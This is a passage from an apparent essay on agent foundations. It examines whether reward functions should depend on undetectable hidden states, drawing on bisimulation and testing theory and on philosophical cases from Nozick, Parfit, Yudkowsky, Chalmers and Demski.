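A reward R that meets Kosoy's averaging condition cannot separate the environments. From m, the agent will see heads forever with probability ½ and tails forever with probability ½. An equal mixture of e₁ and e₂ gives exactly the same responses, so it is the same instrumental state, and the condition requires

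R(m) = ½ · R(e₁) + ½ · R(e₂).

The left side is the expected reward at step 1 in the late environment, and the right side is the expected reward at step 1 in the early one. They are equal whatever values R gives to e₁ and e₂. From step 2 onward, the two environments have the same states with the same probabilities. The reward |2p − 1| does not satisfy the condition, because it gives m a reward of 0 where the condition requires 1.

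The same argument covers any two interaction-equivalent models. After a history h, the average of R over the hidden states, weighted by the agent's beliefs, equals the value of R for the environment as it stands after h. That environment responds identically in both models, so every policy has the same expected reward in both. Making the reward a function of instrumental states does not by itself guarantee equal expected rewards. For example, |2p − 1| in each hidden state depends only on how the environment would respond from there, but its expected value depends on when the coin landed.

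A reward that breaks the condition can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent can press one button to have the coin tossed early and another to have it tossed late. An agent with the reward |2p − 1| prefers the first button, while an agent whose reward meets the condition is indifferent. But a model with the buttons swapped would produce the same observations, so the first agent's choice depends on its prior odds between the two models, which no evidence can change.

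### Running the same state twice

The difference between the environments is detectable in principle, by somebody with more power than the agent. Larsen and Skou showed this in 1991 with a theory of testing. They treated a process as a black box with one button for each action. When a tester presses a button, either it goes down and the hidden state changes, or it refuses to move. As van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005) explain in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, the tester can also save the state and restore it later. This is equivalent to making copies of the state and experimenting on each one separately. A test takes one of three forms:

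- Do nothing, which always succeeds.
- Press a button and, if it goes down, carry out another test.
- Copy the current state, carry out one test on each copy, and count a success only if both succeed.

The copies run independently, so the probability that both tests succeed is the product of the separate probabilities.

In the coin example, suppose button a leads to the blank, and button b then goes down only if the coin shows heads. Pressing a and then b succeeds with probability ½ in both environments. Now suppose the tester presses a, copies the state and presses b on both copies. In the early environment the coin has already landed, so the copies always agree, and b succeeds on both with probability ½. In the late environment each copy gets its own toss, so b succeeds on both with probability ½ · ½ = ¼. Van Breugel and colleagues use a pair of processes with the same probabilities to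 show why testers need to copy.

Copying also makes it possible to measure a reward that breaks the averaging condition. Suppose the tester scores 1 when two copies agree and −1 when they disagree. From a state with a given p, the average score is

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

This is 1 in e₁ and e₂ and 0 in m, just like |2p − 1|. The two formulas differ for other values of p, such as p = 0.9, where they give 0.64 and 0.8. More copies allow higher powers of p, and sums of such powers can approximate |2p − 1| as closely as the tester likes. Van Breugel and colleagues use a similar approximation of an absolute value in the proof of their main theorem.

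By the theorem, two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability. Larsen and Skou had proved a version for systems in which every transition probability is a multiple of some fixed number. Their tester also recorded which parts of a test had failed. Van Breugel and colleagues removed the restriction on probabilities and showed that recording successes is enough.

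*Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) gives a simpler proof for systems with finitely many states, which shows why copying reveals so much. Suppose a process moves at random to a hidden state from which some test succeeds with probability p. If we then make m copies and test each one, the chance that all of them pass is the average of pᵐ. If p has n possible positive values, two processes that agree on these averages for m = 1 to n must also agree on the probability of each value.

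Two copies are not always enough. Suppose process A has a ¼ chance of drawing a coin that never lands heads and a ¾ chance of drawing one that lands heads two times in three. Process B has a ¾ chance of drawing a coin that lands heads one time in three and a ¼ chance of drawing one that always lands heads.

| Number of copies | Probability that all show heads in A | Probability that all show heads in B |
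|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 2/9, about 0.22 | 5/18, about 0.28 |

An agent that lives through its history only once cannot run any of these copying tests. It reaches step 1 once, and after its next observation it cannot return to that state. Restarting the whole process would not help, because each restart brings a new toss, and after a thousand restarts the agent would have seen heads about half the time in either environment. The copies have to be made at step 1, after the early toss and before the late one.

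Someone running the environment as a computer simulation could save it at step 1 and continue from there twice. This test works only if the saved file leaves out the random number generator's state. If the file includes it, both continuations of the late environment produce the same result, because that toss was already settled too. An agent could run the test itself if one of its actions saved and restored the state. But the results would then be part of its observations, so the two environments, with this action added, would no longer be interaction equivalent.

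### Whether bisimulation is too fine

Some computer scientists see the dependence on copying as a reason to use a coarser standard. Kwiatkowska and Norman (1998) argue in *A Testing Equivalence for Reactive Probabilistic Processes* that bisimulation is too fine because it distinguishes two processes that differ only in whether a coin toss comes before or after an action. Song and colleagues make a similar argument.

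Kwiatkowska and Norman's testers can also copy a process, but must press a different button on each copy. They interpret the copies as showing what a single run would do if the environment offered different actions. In their coin example, only one button works after the first action, so the copies cannot reveal whether the coin has landed.

This restricted copying can still reveal differences that a single history cannot. On her one trip, the donor could not distinguish a charity that hung nets in both villages or neither, with equal probability, from one that hung a single net in a random village. If she could send one copy of herself north and another south, both would find a net with probability ½ under the first charity and never under the second. Kwiatkowska and Norman give a pair of processes with the same structure as an example of a difference that their equivalence should preserve.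 Their equivalence would therefore allow the donor to wish for a net in at least one village, which the averaging condition excludes. That wish has an expected value of ½ under the first charity and 1 under the second.

Critics of bisimulation made a similar case for processes whose choices have no fixed probabilities. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) proves that no programming language in a broad class with well-structured rules has programs that can expose every difference bisimulation recognizes. In one example, a process performs *a* and can continue with either *b* then *c* or *b* then *d*. A second process can do the same, but can also perform *a* in a way that leaves only *b* then *c*. The two are not bisimilar, but they are interchangeable in every program in these languages.

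Operations that copy processes do not close this gap. Bloom and colleagues show that the only differences detectable in a language with copying are those captured by "ready simulation", a coarser relation than bisimulation. Without probabilities, testing any number of copies cannot rule out that a process could continue in another way. In Larsen and Skou's setting, the frequencies of the results provide the missing information.

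These disagreements are about what a tester can do. The relevant test for an agent with one history is a single run, which detects only differences in interaction.

### Comparing beliefs

Castro and colleagues describe a procedure that shows what bisimulation adds to interaction equivalence. The procedure first groups states by label. It then regroups them, keeping two states together only if they have the same label and give every sequence of later labels the same probability under every fixed sequence of actions. It uses the new groups as labels and repeats the regrouping until nothing changes. The final groups are the bisimulation classes.

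In the two-coin example this takes two rounds. The start states E and L stay in the same group after the first round, because both lead to a blank and then to heads or tails with equal probability. But e₁, e₂ and m lead to different predictions, so they go into separate groups. The second round treats these groups as labels. E leads to the group of e₁ or the group of e₂, while L leads to the group of m, so E and L separate. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every system. Bisimulation compares states as if an observer could see the hidden group at every step.

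The two-coin difference disappears when beliefs replace states, because the agent's beliefs after the blank give the same predictions in both environments.

A comparison of beliefs must track which observation led to which belief. Castro and colleagues give an example with two starting points, s and s′. From s, the agent sees either ω₁ followed by ω₃ or ω₂ followed by ω₄, each with probability ½. From s′, it sees either ω₁ followed by ω₄ or ω₂ followed by ω₃, again with probability ½ each. A "weak" form of belief bisimulation checks the probabilities of the next observations separately from the probabilities of the next classes of beliefs. Both checks succeed, even though the sequence ω₁ω₃ has probability ½ from s and 0 from s′. The "strong" form compares the updated beliefs after each particular observation, so it separates s from s′. Belief bisimulation was originally a relation within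 one system, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* adapts it to the beliefs of two different POMDPs.

Using beliefs removes the difference in the two-coin example only if equivalent beliefs have to match in observations alone. Castro and colleagues also require them to give the same rewards. With the reward |2p − 1|, the agent's belief after the blank gives a reward of 1 in the early environment and 0 in the late one, so the two beliefs are not equivalent.

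A reward that meets the averaging condition can still fail Castro and colleagues' test. Suppose e₁ is worth 1, e₂ is worth 0 and m is worth ½. The average is ½ in both environments, but the early reward is either 0 or 1, while the late reward is always ½. They compare whole distributions of rewards because features such as the variance may matter. That is reasonable when the agent receives its rewards as part of the trajectory. If the agent never perceives them and maximizes only their expected value, equal averages are enough.

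### Properties that need a label

Copying can at least reveal the coin's timing, but some other hidden facts can't be detected even that way. In Kosoy's example of an unlearnable reward, states s₁ and s₂ give the same observation and respond identically to every action, so they are bisimilar even though they have different values. Any number of copies of s₁ would therefore look the same as an equal number of copies of s₂. If a designer simplifies the model by merging bisimilar states, s₁ and s₂ become one state, and the reward can no longer assign them different values.

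The designer can prevent the merger by adding the reward to the label, but bisimulation then reflects the goal only because the designer has already written it into the definition. In the framework of van Breugel and colleagues, whether a button goes down serves as the label. They point out that all processes would be bisimilar if every button always went down.

The coin example shows that bisimulation can easily miss a difference that matters to the intended goal. In a third environment, nobody tosses the coin until after step 1, but a magnet guarantees that it will land heads. Its state at step 1 shows a blank and moves to H with certainty, exactly like e₁, so the two states are bisimilar even though the coin is already lying heads up in e₁. With observation labels alone, the designer can use bisimulation to express the goal that the next result is certain to be heads, but has to add the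 coin's position to the label to express the goal that the coin is lying heads up.

Once the labels are chosen, bisimulation determines which other distinctions the model must keep. Suppose somebody wants the lamp in the sealed room to be lit and adds "lamp lit" to the label. Two states that differ in how the buttons are wired to the lamp must now stay separate, because the wiring affects later labels. States that differ only in the colour of the wires can merge. Bisimilar states give every sequence of labels the same probability under every sequence of actions, so merging them does not change the expected value of a utility function on those sequences.

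*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) applies the same idea to histories. It groups histories that lead to the same predictions into "causal states" and proves that histories in the same group are bisimilar. An agent can then plan using the groups, because the optimal values for this smaller problem are also optimal for the original one. The result relies on a definition of equivalence that requires rewards to match, so here too the problem description has to include the goal before histories are grouped.

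Adding the label "lamp lit" to two models in which different buttons light the lamp does not change the agent's odds between them, because the label provides no evidence about which model is correct.

### What an agent with hidden-state goals must know

A recent theorem shows more precisely what such goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a result by Richens, Everitt and Abel, who showed that anyone can reconstruct an approximate model of an environment from the choices of an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. Their result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

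The method works like a series of bets. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Consider the next n times that the agent takes action a in state s, and offer it a choice between two goals:

- If its first action is x, it succeeds if s′ follows at most k times.
- If its first action is y, it succeeds if s′ follows more than k times.

An optimal agent picks the more probable goal. As k rises from 0 to n, its first action switches from y to x near k = pn, and the switching point gives an estimate of p. For p = 0.35 and n = 20, the probability of "at most 6" is about 0.42 and the probability of "at most 7" is about 0.60. The last k at which the agent chooses y is therefore 6, and the estimate is 6/20 = 0.30. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible policy, because an agent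 held to a lower standard could choose its first action by tossing a coin every time, which would reveal nothing about p.

Cifuentes proves that the method still works when the agent sees only observations, even if every state looks the same. Such an agent can never tell where it is, but after its first action it can move at random. The goals have no time limit, so it will eventually complete the n attempts, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and that choice depends on p. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty.

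An agent with a goal about its observations, by contrast, can be optimal without knowing anything about p. If all states look alike, every policy does equally well at such a goal. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover from an agent with observation goals in less extreme environments.

The theorem establishes what a successful agent must encode, but not how the agent could learn it. Suppose all states look alike in two environments, and the probability p that s′ follows an attempt is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The environments are interaction equivalent, so an agent offered a bet that s′ will follow its next attempt accepts with the same probability q in both. It succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) in the first and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) in the second. These add up to 1, so no agent can do better than ½ in both. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time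 in the true environment, its knowledge of p must have come from its designer, its prior or luck.

### Goals at each level of description

The table lists the levels of description, each with an example of a goal about the coin. From interaction equivalence downward, each level can distinguish environments that the level above it treats as the same. The bisimulation row assumes that the labels contain only observations.

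| Level | Goals it can express | Example | What fixes their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | What the agent did and observed | Heads appeared at step 2 | The agent's record of its actions and observations |
| Interaction equivalence | What the agent would find if it looked, subject to the averaging condition | Heads is likely to appear next | The environment's responses, which an experiment can estimate |
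| Bisimulation | Whether a later observation is already settled | The next result is certain, whichever it is | How the hidden states branch, which a tester could check by copying them but the agent cannot |
| Labelled states | Any hidden property that somebody includes in the labels | The coin lies heads up at step 1 | The designer's labels and the agent's prior over models |
| Program | Any feature of the program that generates the world | The program stores the coin as a single bit | The designer's rule for reading programs and a prior that depends on the programming language |

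## Whether facts that can never be detected should be valued

A designer can write a utility function that rewards a lit lamp in a sealed room, and an agent can maximize its expected value, but that does not show that anyone has a reason to care about the lamp. Expected utility theory does not settle this, because it only requires preferences to be consistent, and a consistent agent could want almost anything. Philosophers who think undetected facts matter argue from examples of things people already care about. But most of these examples involve facts that are not hidden from everyone. Some are hidden from one agent but known to others, and some can be discovered now but not later.

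### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains while they float in a tank and gives them any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. In the tank, they think it is all really happening. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel. He suggested that they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

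An agent with an observation-only utility would plug into Nozick's experience machine if the experiences were good enough. But an agent can refuse without having a hidden-state utility, because entering the machine is an action, and a history utility can penalize it. In Nozick's 1989 version, customers forget that they entered, but they still know what they are doing when they decide. The people who run the machine know throughout that the customers are inside it.

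Nozick's 1989 text also describes a deception that the victim never chose. He writes that few parents would want their children to have happy lives that depended on "deceptions they would never detect". In his example, critics and friends pretend to admire the grown child's work, a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs, and the victim's seemingly loving children hate them. Other people know about the deceptions, and the victim could find out by coming home early. The case is good evidence that people care about facts they never detect, but it leaves open whether they care about facts that nobody could detect.

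Some critics doubt the intuition about the machine. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* discusses a reversed version, in which people learn that they are already in the machine and may leave. Most choose to stay. The article quotes Buscicchi, who infers that familiarity seems to matter more than reality. This explanation works less well for the deceived child, because a parent who wishes a child an honest life is not giving up a familiar life.

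### Strangers and the dead

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her chances. By the end of the journey, he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares. She and her friends will know whether she succeeds, and Parfit could find out too if he asked for her address before she got off.

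Wanting something is different from benefiting from it. In the appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit wants a stranger with an apparently fatal disease to be cured, and never learns that she later was. If the fulfilment of any desire benefits the person who has it, her cure made his life go better, which Parfit finds implausible. He also considers the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, an exile who will never hear from his children again is worse off if their lives fail because he brought them up badly, but not if an avalanche kills one of them. It can still be reasonable to want the stranger cured, and a utility function can describe what an agent is trying to bring about without measuring how well the agent's own life goes.

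Parfit also wants Venice to survive after his death. If he had worked for fifty years to save it, the Success Theory would imply that a flood after his death made his life worse. He thinks one could defend either accepting or denying this. But he argues that anyone who thinks the exile's ignorance makes no difference should think the same about death, because death only ensures that a person never finds out.

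This argument raises a difficulty for instrumental reward functions, which count the net only while the donor could still go and see it. A donor who never meant to go may doubt that the net should stop counting once the last flight there has left. These reward functions also assign the same value to whatever happens after an agent's death.

### The ship beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, imagines a spaceship that sets out for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time the crew found a colony, the universe's expansion will have accelerated too much for them ever to send a message back. He asks whether the happy lives people would live there make the launch worth the effort, or whether we should think the ship stops existing on the way.

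The colonists would know how their own lives were going, but people on Earth could find out only by boarding the ship before it left.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". People believe certain simple equations because these predict what people observe, and the equations imply that the ship goes on existing. A law that destroys ships at the horizon would be an extra assumption. The 2^(−|q|) prior gives less weight to longer programs, and a program gets longer with each law it has to state, but not with each star or colonist that follows from those laws.

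Yudkowsky says believing that the ship survives is more than a preference for simple stories about invisible things, because the evidence supports the laws and the laws imply its survival. But the same evidence fits the laws with the exception equally well. Once the ship has left, the programs with and without the exception are interaction equivalent for everyone on Earth, so the odds between them never change, and only simplicity favours the one without it.

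The distinction does explain why the ship seems different from the sealed lamp. Well-tested laws imply that the ship survives, but nothing the agent has learned implies that button A lights the lamp. Yudkowsky advises leaving undetectable things that no tested law implies at their prior probability, and doubts that beliefs about them are worth tracking. He admits that, in theory, such beliefs matter when the stakes are enormous. In his example, undetectable demons will torture 3↑↑↑3 people, a number written as an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes, for a year if anyone ever says "Niblick". If the demons take 100 bits to describe, their prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰, but an agent that counts every victim equally would still never say the word. Bounded utility removes the problem because, if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the demons can change an expected utility by at most about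 10⁻³⁰.

| Fact | Who could detect it | Whether the agent could |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's experiences are fake | The operators | Yes, before entering |
| Friends and family are pretending | The friends and family | Yes, at any time |
| The stranger on the train succeeds | The stranger and her friends | Yes, by keeping in touch |
| Venice survives the agent's death | People alive then | No |
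| The colonists are happy | The colonists | Only by joining the ship |
| The sealed lamp is lit | Nobody | No |

### A being that changes nothing

Kosoy's example of a goal not worth having is the closest to the lamp example. She imagines a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of people in Africa. The world would behave the same whether or not the Monster existed and whatever condition it was in, so the donor could never find out how to help it.

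The comparison supports a narrower rule than the one Kosoy adopts. Her Monster has no effect on the world, and so none on anybody in it, whereas an instrumental state leaves out everything a single agent could not observe. Her rule therefore also excludes the colony after the launch and Venice after the agent's death, although both matter a great deal to other people. Caring about the Monster also seems silly because, unlike with the colonists, there is no reason to believe it exists.

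Tim Tyler objected more broadly in an online discussion of Dewey's work. He thought a utility function should depend on the agent's expected sensory inputs and internal state, and that an agent has no way to maximize what it does not observe. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in the Implied Invisible* similarly worried that if a person cares about things beyond the horizon, those things would affect the person's utility although they cannot affect the person.

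Tyler is right that an agent can calculate only from its history and its model, and must estimate everything else. But as the replacement of u by ũ showed, maximizing the estimate selects the same policies as maximizing the expected value of the hidden quantity. If the laws of physics are as people believe, launching the ship leads to more happy colonists than keeping it on the ground, whether or not any signal returns.

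### When a simulation makes beliefs true

Nozick set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences form a real world of their own. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that a simulated world can be real to somebody who has always lived in it. He considers a person whose mind has always exchanged inputs and outputs with a computer simulation of an entire world. He argues that most of this person's beliefs are true, although they seem false, because the situation amounts to three claims about the person's world: beings outside its space and time created it, computation underlies its physics, and minds lie outside it but interact with it. If these claims were true, tables and hands would still exist, but their composition would be surprising, as it is according to quantum mechanics. When the person thinks "I have hair", "hair" refers to hair in the simulation, so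 the thought is true.

The result changes if the person entered the simulation recently. Someone who entered yesterday and now believes they are in a Las Vegas casino is mistaken, because their idea of Las Vegas comes from the city outside. Nozick's customers are in the same position, so Chalmers's argument gives them no reason to plug in. Chalmers also thinks the word "friend" does not shift its reference as "hair" does, so a simulated friend must have a mind to count as a friend, either because another person is connected to the simulation or because computation is enough for consciousness.

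The argument implies that the donor need not care about one undetectable possibility, that she and the villagers have always lived in a complete simulation, because even then her net protects a family.

Another of Chalmers's hypotheses is worse for the donor. The simulators might save effort by simulating only her surroundings and adding new places when she travels. Chalmers says her beliefs about nearby things would then be true, but many of her beliefs about distant things would be false. If she ever visited the village, careful simulators would show her a net over a bed and a family who remember sleeping under it for months. This world is interaction equivalent to one with a permanent village, so an instrumental reward function must give both the same value. But if the donor stays at home, the village never exists and she has helped nobody. Chalmers compares this kind of world to *The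 Truman Show*, a film in which actors maintain a false town around one man. He thinks discovering that you live in such a world would be far more disturbing than discovering that you live in a complete simulation.

### Newman's objection

Chalmers's argument depends on the view that perception and science reveal the world's structure, meaning its pattern of causes and effects, but not what things are like in themselves. A complete simulation has the same structure as the world it simulates. *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (Chalmers, 2018) makes this the explicit basis of his reply to sceptics. Bertrand Russell had defended a similar view in 1927. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, he held that we can infer the structure of the external world, although nothing guarantees that its qualities resemble our experiences. The mathematician Max Newman replied that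 Russell's claim was true but trivial.

Newman's reply uses the fact that, in logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. A theory might consist only of the claim that there are hidden things x, y and z, and a relation R that holds from x to y and from y to z. This theory is true of a teapot, the Moon and a left shoe if R is the set of pairs (teapot, Moon) and (Moon, shoe). A similar choice of R would make it true of any other three objects, so the theory implies only that the hidden world contains at least three things.

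A theory that also mentions observable things has more content than this. To isolate a theory's structure, philosophers write its Ramsey sentence, which keeps the observational terms and replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that …". *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) notes that such a sentence requires the theory to fit the observations. Beyond that fit, it adds only a claim about how many things there are. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, finds a second way to read Russell, on which we know something far from trivial, the particular structure of the relations between hidden objects, though not which object is which.

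These works are about knowledge and do not discuss utility functions, but the objection seems to apply to goals about hidden states too. Suppose the donor's utility is 1 if some hidden thing is related to her payment, her photograph and the rest of the hidden world as a hanging net is in her model. If any set of pairs can serve as the relation, a world where a thief took the net also fits this description, as long as her history is the same and there are enough hidden things. Her goal would then be about her own history and the number of hidden things rather than about a net.

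She can escape this result by requiring the relation to be causation. Chalmers counts causal concepts among the few we grasp directly, whatever our surroundings. He also holds that a computer implements a simulation only if its states would interact in the right way under other conditions. A hanging net would stop mosquitoes and a visitor would see it, but neither is true of an arbitrary set of pairs.

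Causal structure helps less with the lamp. The programs q₁ and q₂ differ only in which button lights it. If the lamp has no further effects, swapping the names "lit" and "unlit" turns q₁ into q₂ without changing any causal relation, so causal structure alone does not determine what would fulfil the goal. A designer could add that the sealed lamp is the same kind of thing as lamps elsewhere, and that "lit" means giving off light as they do. The phrase "happy colonists" gets its meaning in the same way, from happy people on Earth. The Monster, as Kosoy describes it, has no familiar counterpart from which the term could get its meaning.

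### Utility attached to propositions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether an agent needs a complete set of world states. He argues against "reductive utility", the view that every possible world is a physical configuration of the universe and that a computable function assigns each one a number. On this view, a person who values beauty would need a function that can identify beauty from a list of particles.

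Demski's alternative, which he takes from the axioms of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, starts with propositions that the agent can think about. Each has a probability P and a utility U. If A and B cannot both be true, their utilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Let A be "a photograph arrives and the net hangs", with probability 0.4 and utility 1, and let B be "a photograph arrives and no net hangs", with probability 0.1 and utility 0. The utility of "a photograph arrives" is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as it was under ũ. The donor could divide A further by whether the net has a hole or who sleeps under it. She never has to reach a description that cannot be divided further, and the axioms assume that none exists.

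This approach also allows some goals that no program could evaluate on complete worlds. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No finite number of days from an endless record can show that the agent will never press it, but the agent can still assign a probability to that. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press, ¼ that it will press on day 1, ⅛ on day 2 and so on. After three days without a press, the probability that it ever will is 1/9. The expected utility is then about −7.8, while pressing now gives 10, so the agent presses.

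The donor can therefore value the net before she knows what the universe is made of. She can also value the proposition that the colonists are happy, although she will never observe whether it is true. But the axioms permit her to value "the sealed lamp is lit" or "the Monster is content" just as much. To call those goals unreasonable, she needs a standard for judging desires. Parfit discusses a man who, knowing all the alternatives, most wants to count the blades of grass on lawns. Theories based only on informed preferences imply that this could be the best life for him, but a theory with an objective list of goods can deny it.

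One reviewer of Demski's essay thinks it offers at best a hint of how an agent could keep a goal when its model changes, because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how their utilities change after an observation. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but has other restrictions. The reviewer also gives a harder version of the button problem, in which a randomly chosen program runs in the background and the agent presses the button on the day the program halts. Anyone can simulate any number of days, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the agent ever presses the button. Demski hopes to treat such cases with logical induction, a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them. He concedes that an agent using it could expect to stop procrastinating and never do so.

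### Answers to the colony and the Monster

Someone who accepts Kosoy's argument could still value the colony by counting facts that anyone could detect, not just those the agent could detect. The colonists, Venice and the stranger would then matter, while the lamp and the Monster would not. This fits most people's judgments better, but it loses the feature that made instrumental rewards learnable, because the agent can no longer estimate its reward by experiment and must rely on its prior or on what other people tell it.

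A defender of hidden-state goals could answer the Monster example that caring about undetectable things does not mean acting on every story about them. If saying grace is as likely to please the Monster as to offend it, the two possibilities cancel. But a prior based on program length need not treat them as equally likely. As with the lamp, the program in which grace pleases the Monster could be slightly shorter, and an agent that cares about the Monster would then say grace forever. The defender therefore does better to follow Yudkowsky and give weight only to what well-tested laws imply.

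The village that exists only when somebody visits is a harder case for both sides. If the donor gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.01, helping the village is worth only 0.99 times as much to her as giving the same help to someone in front of her. No evidence could ever correct this factor, and under another programming language it might be 0.5. Kosoy's rule avoids this arbitrariness by valuing the two kinds of village equally, but it therefore counts a donation as a success even if no family ever sleeps under the net.
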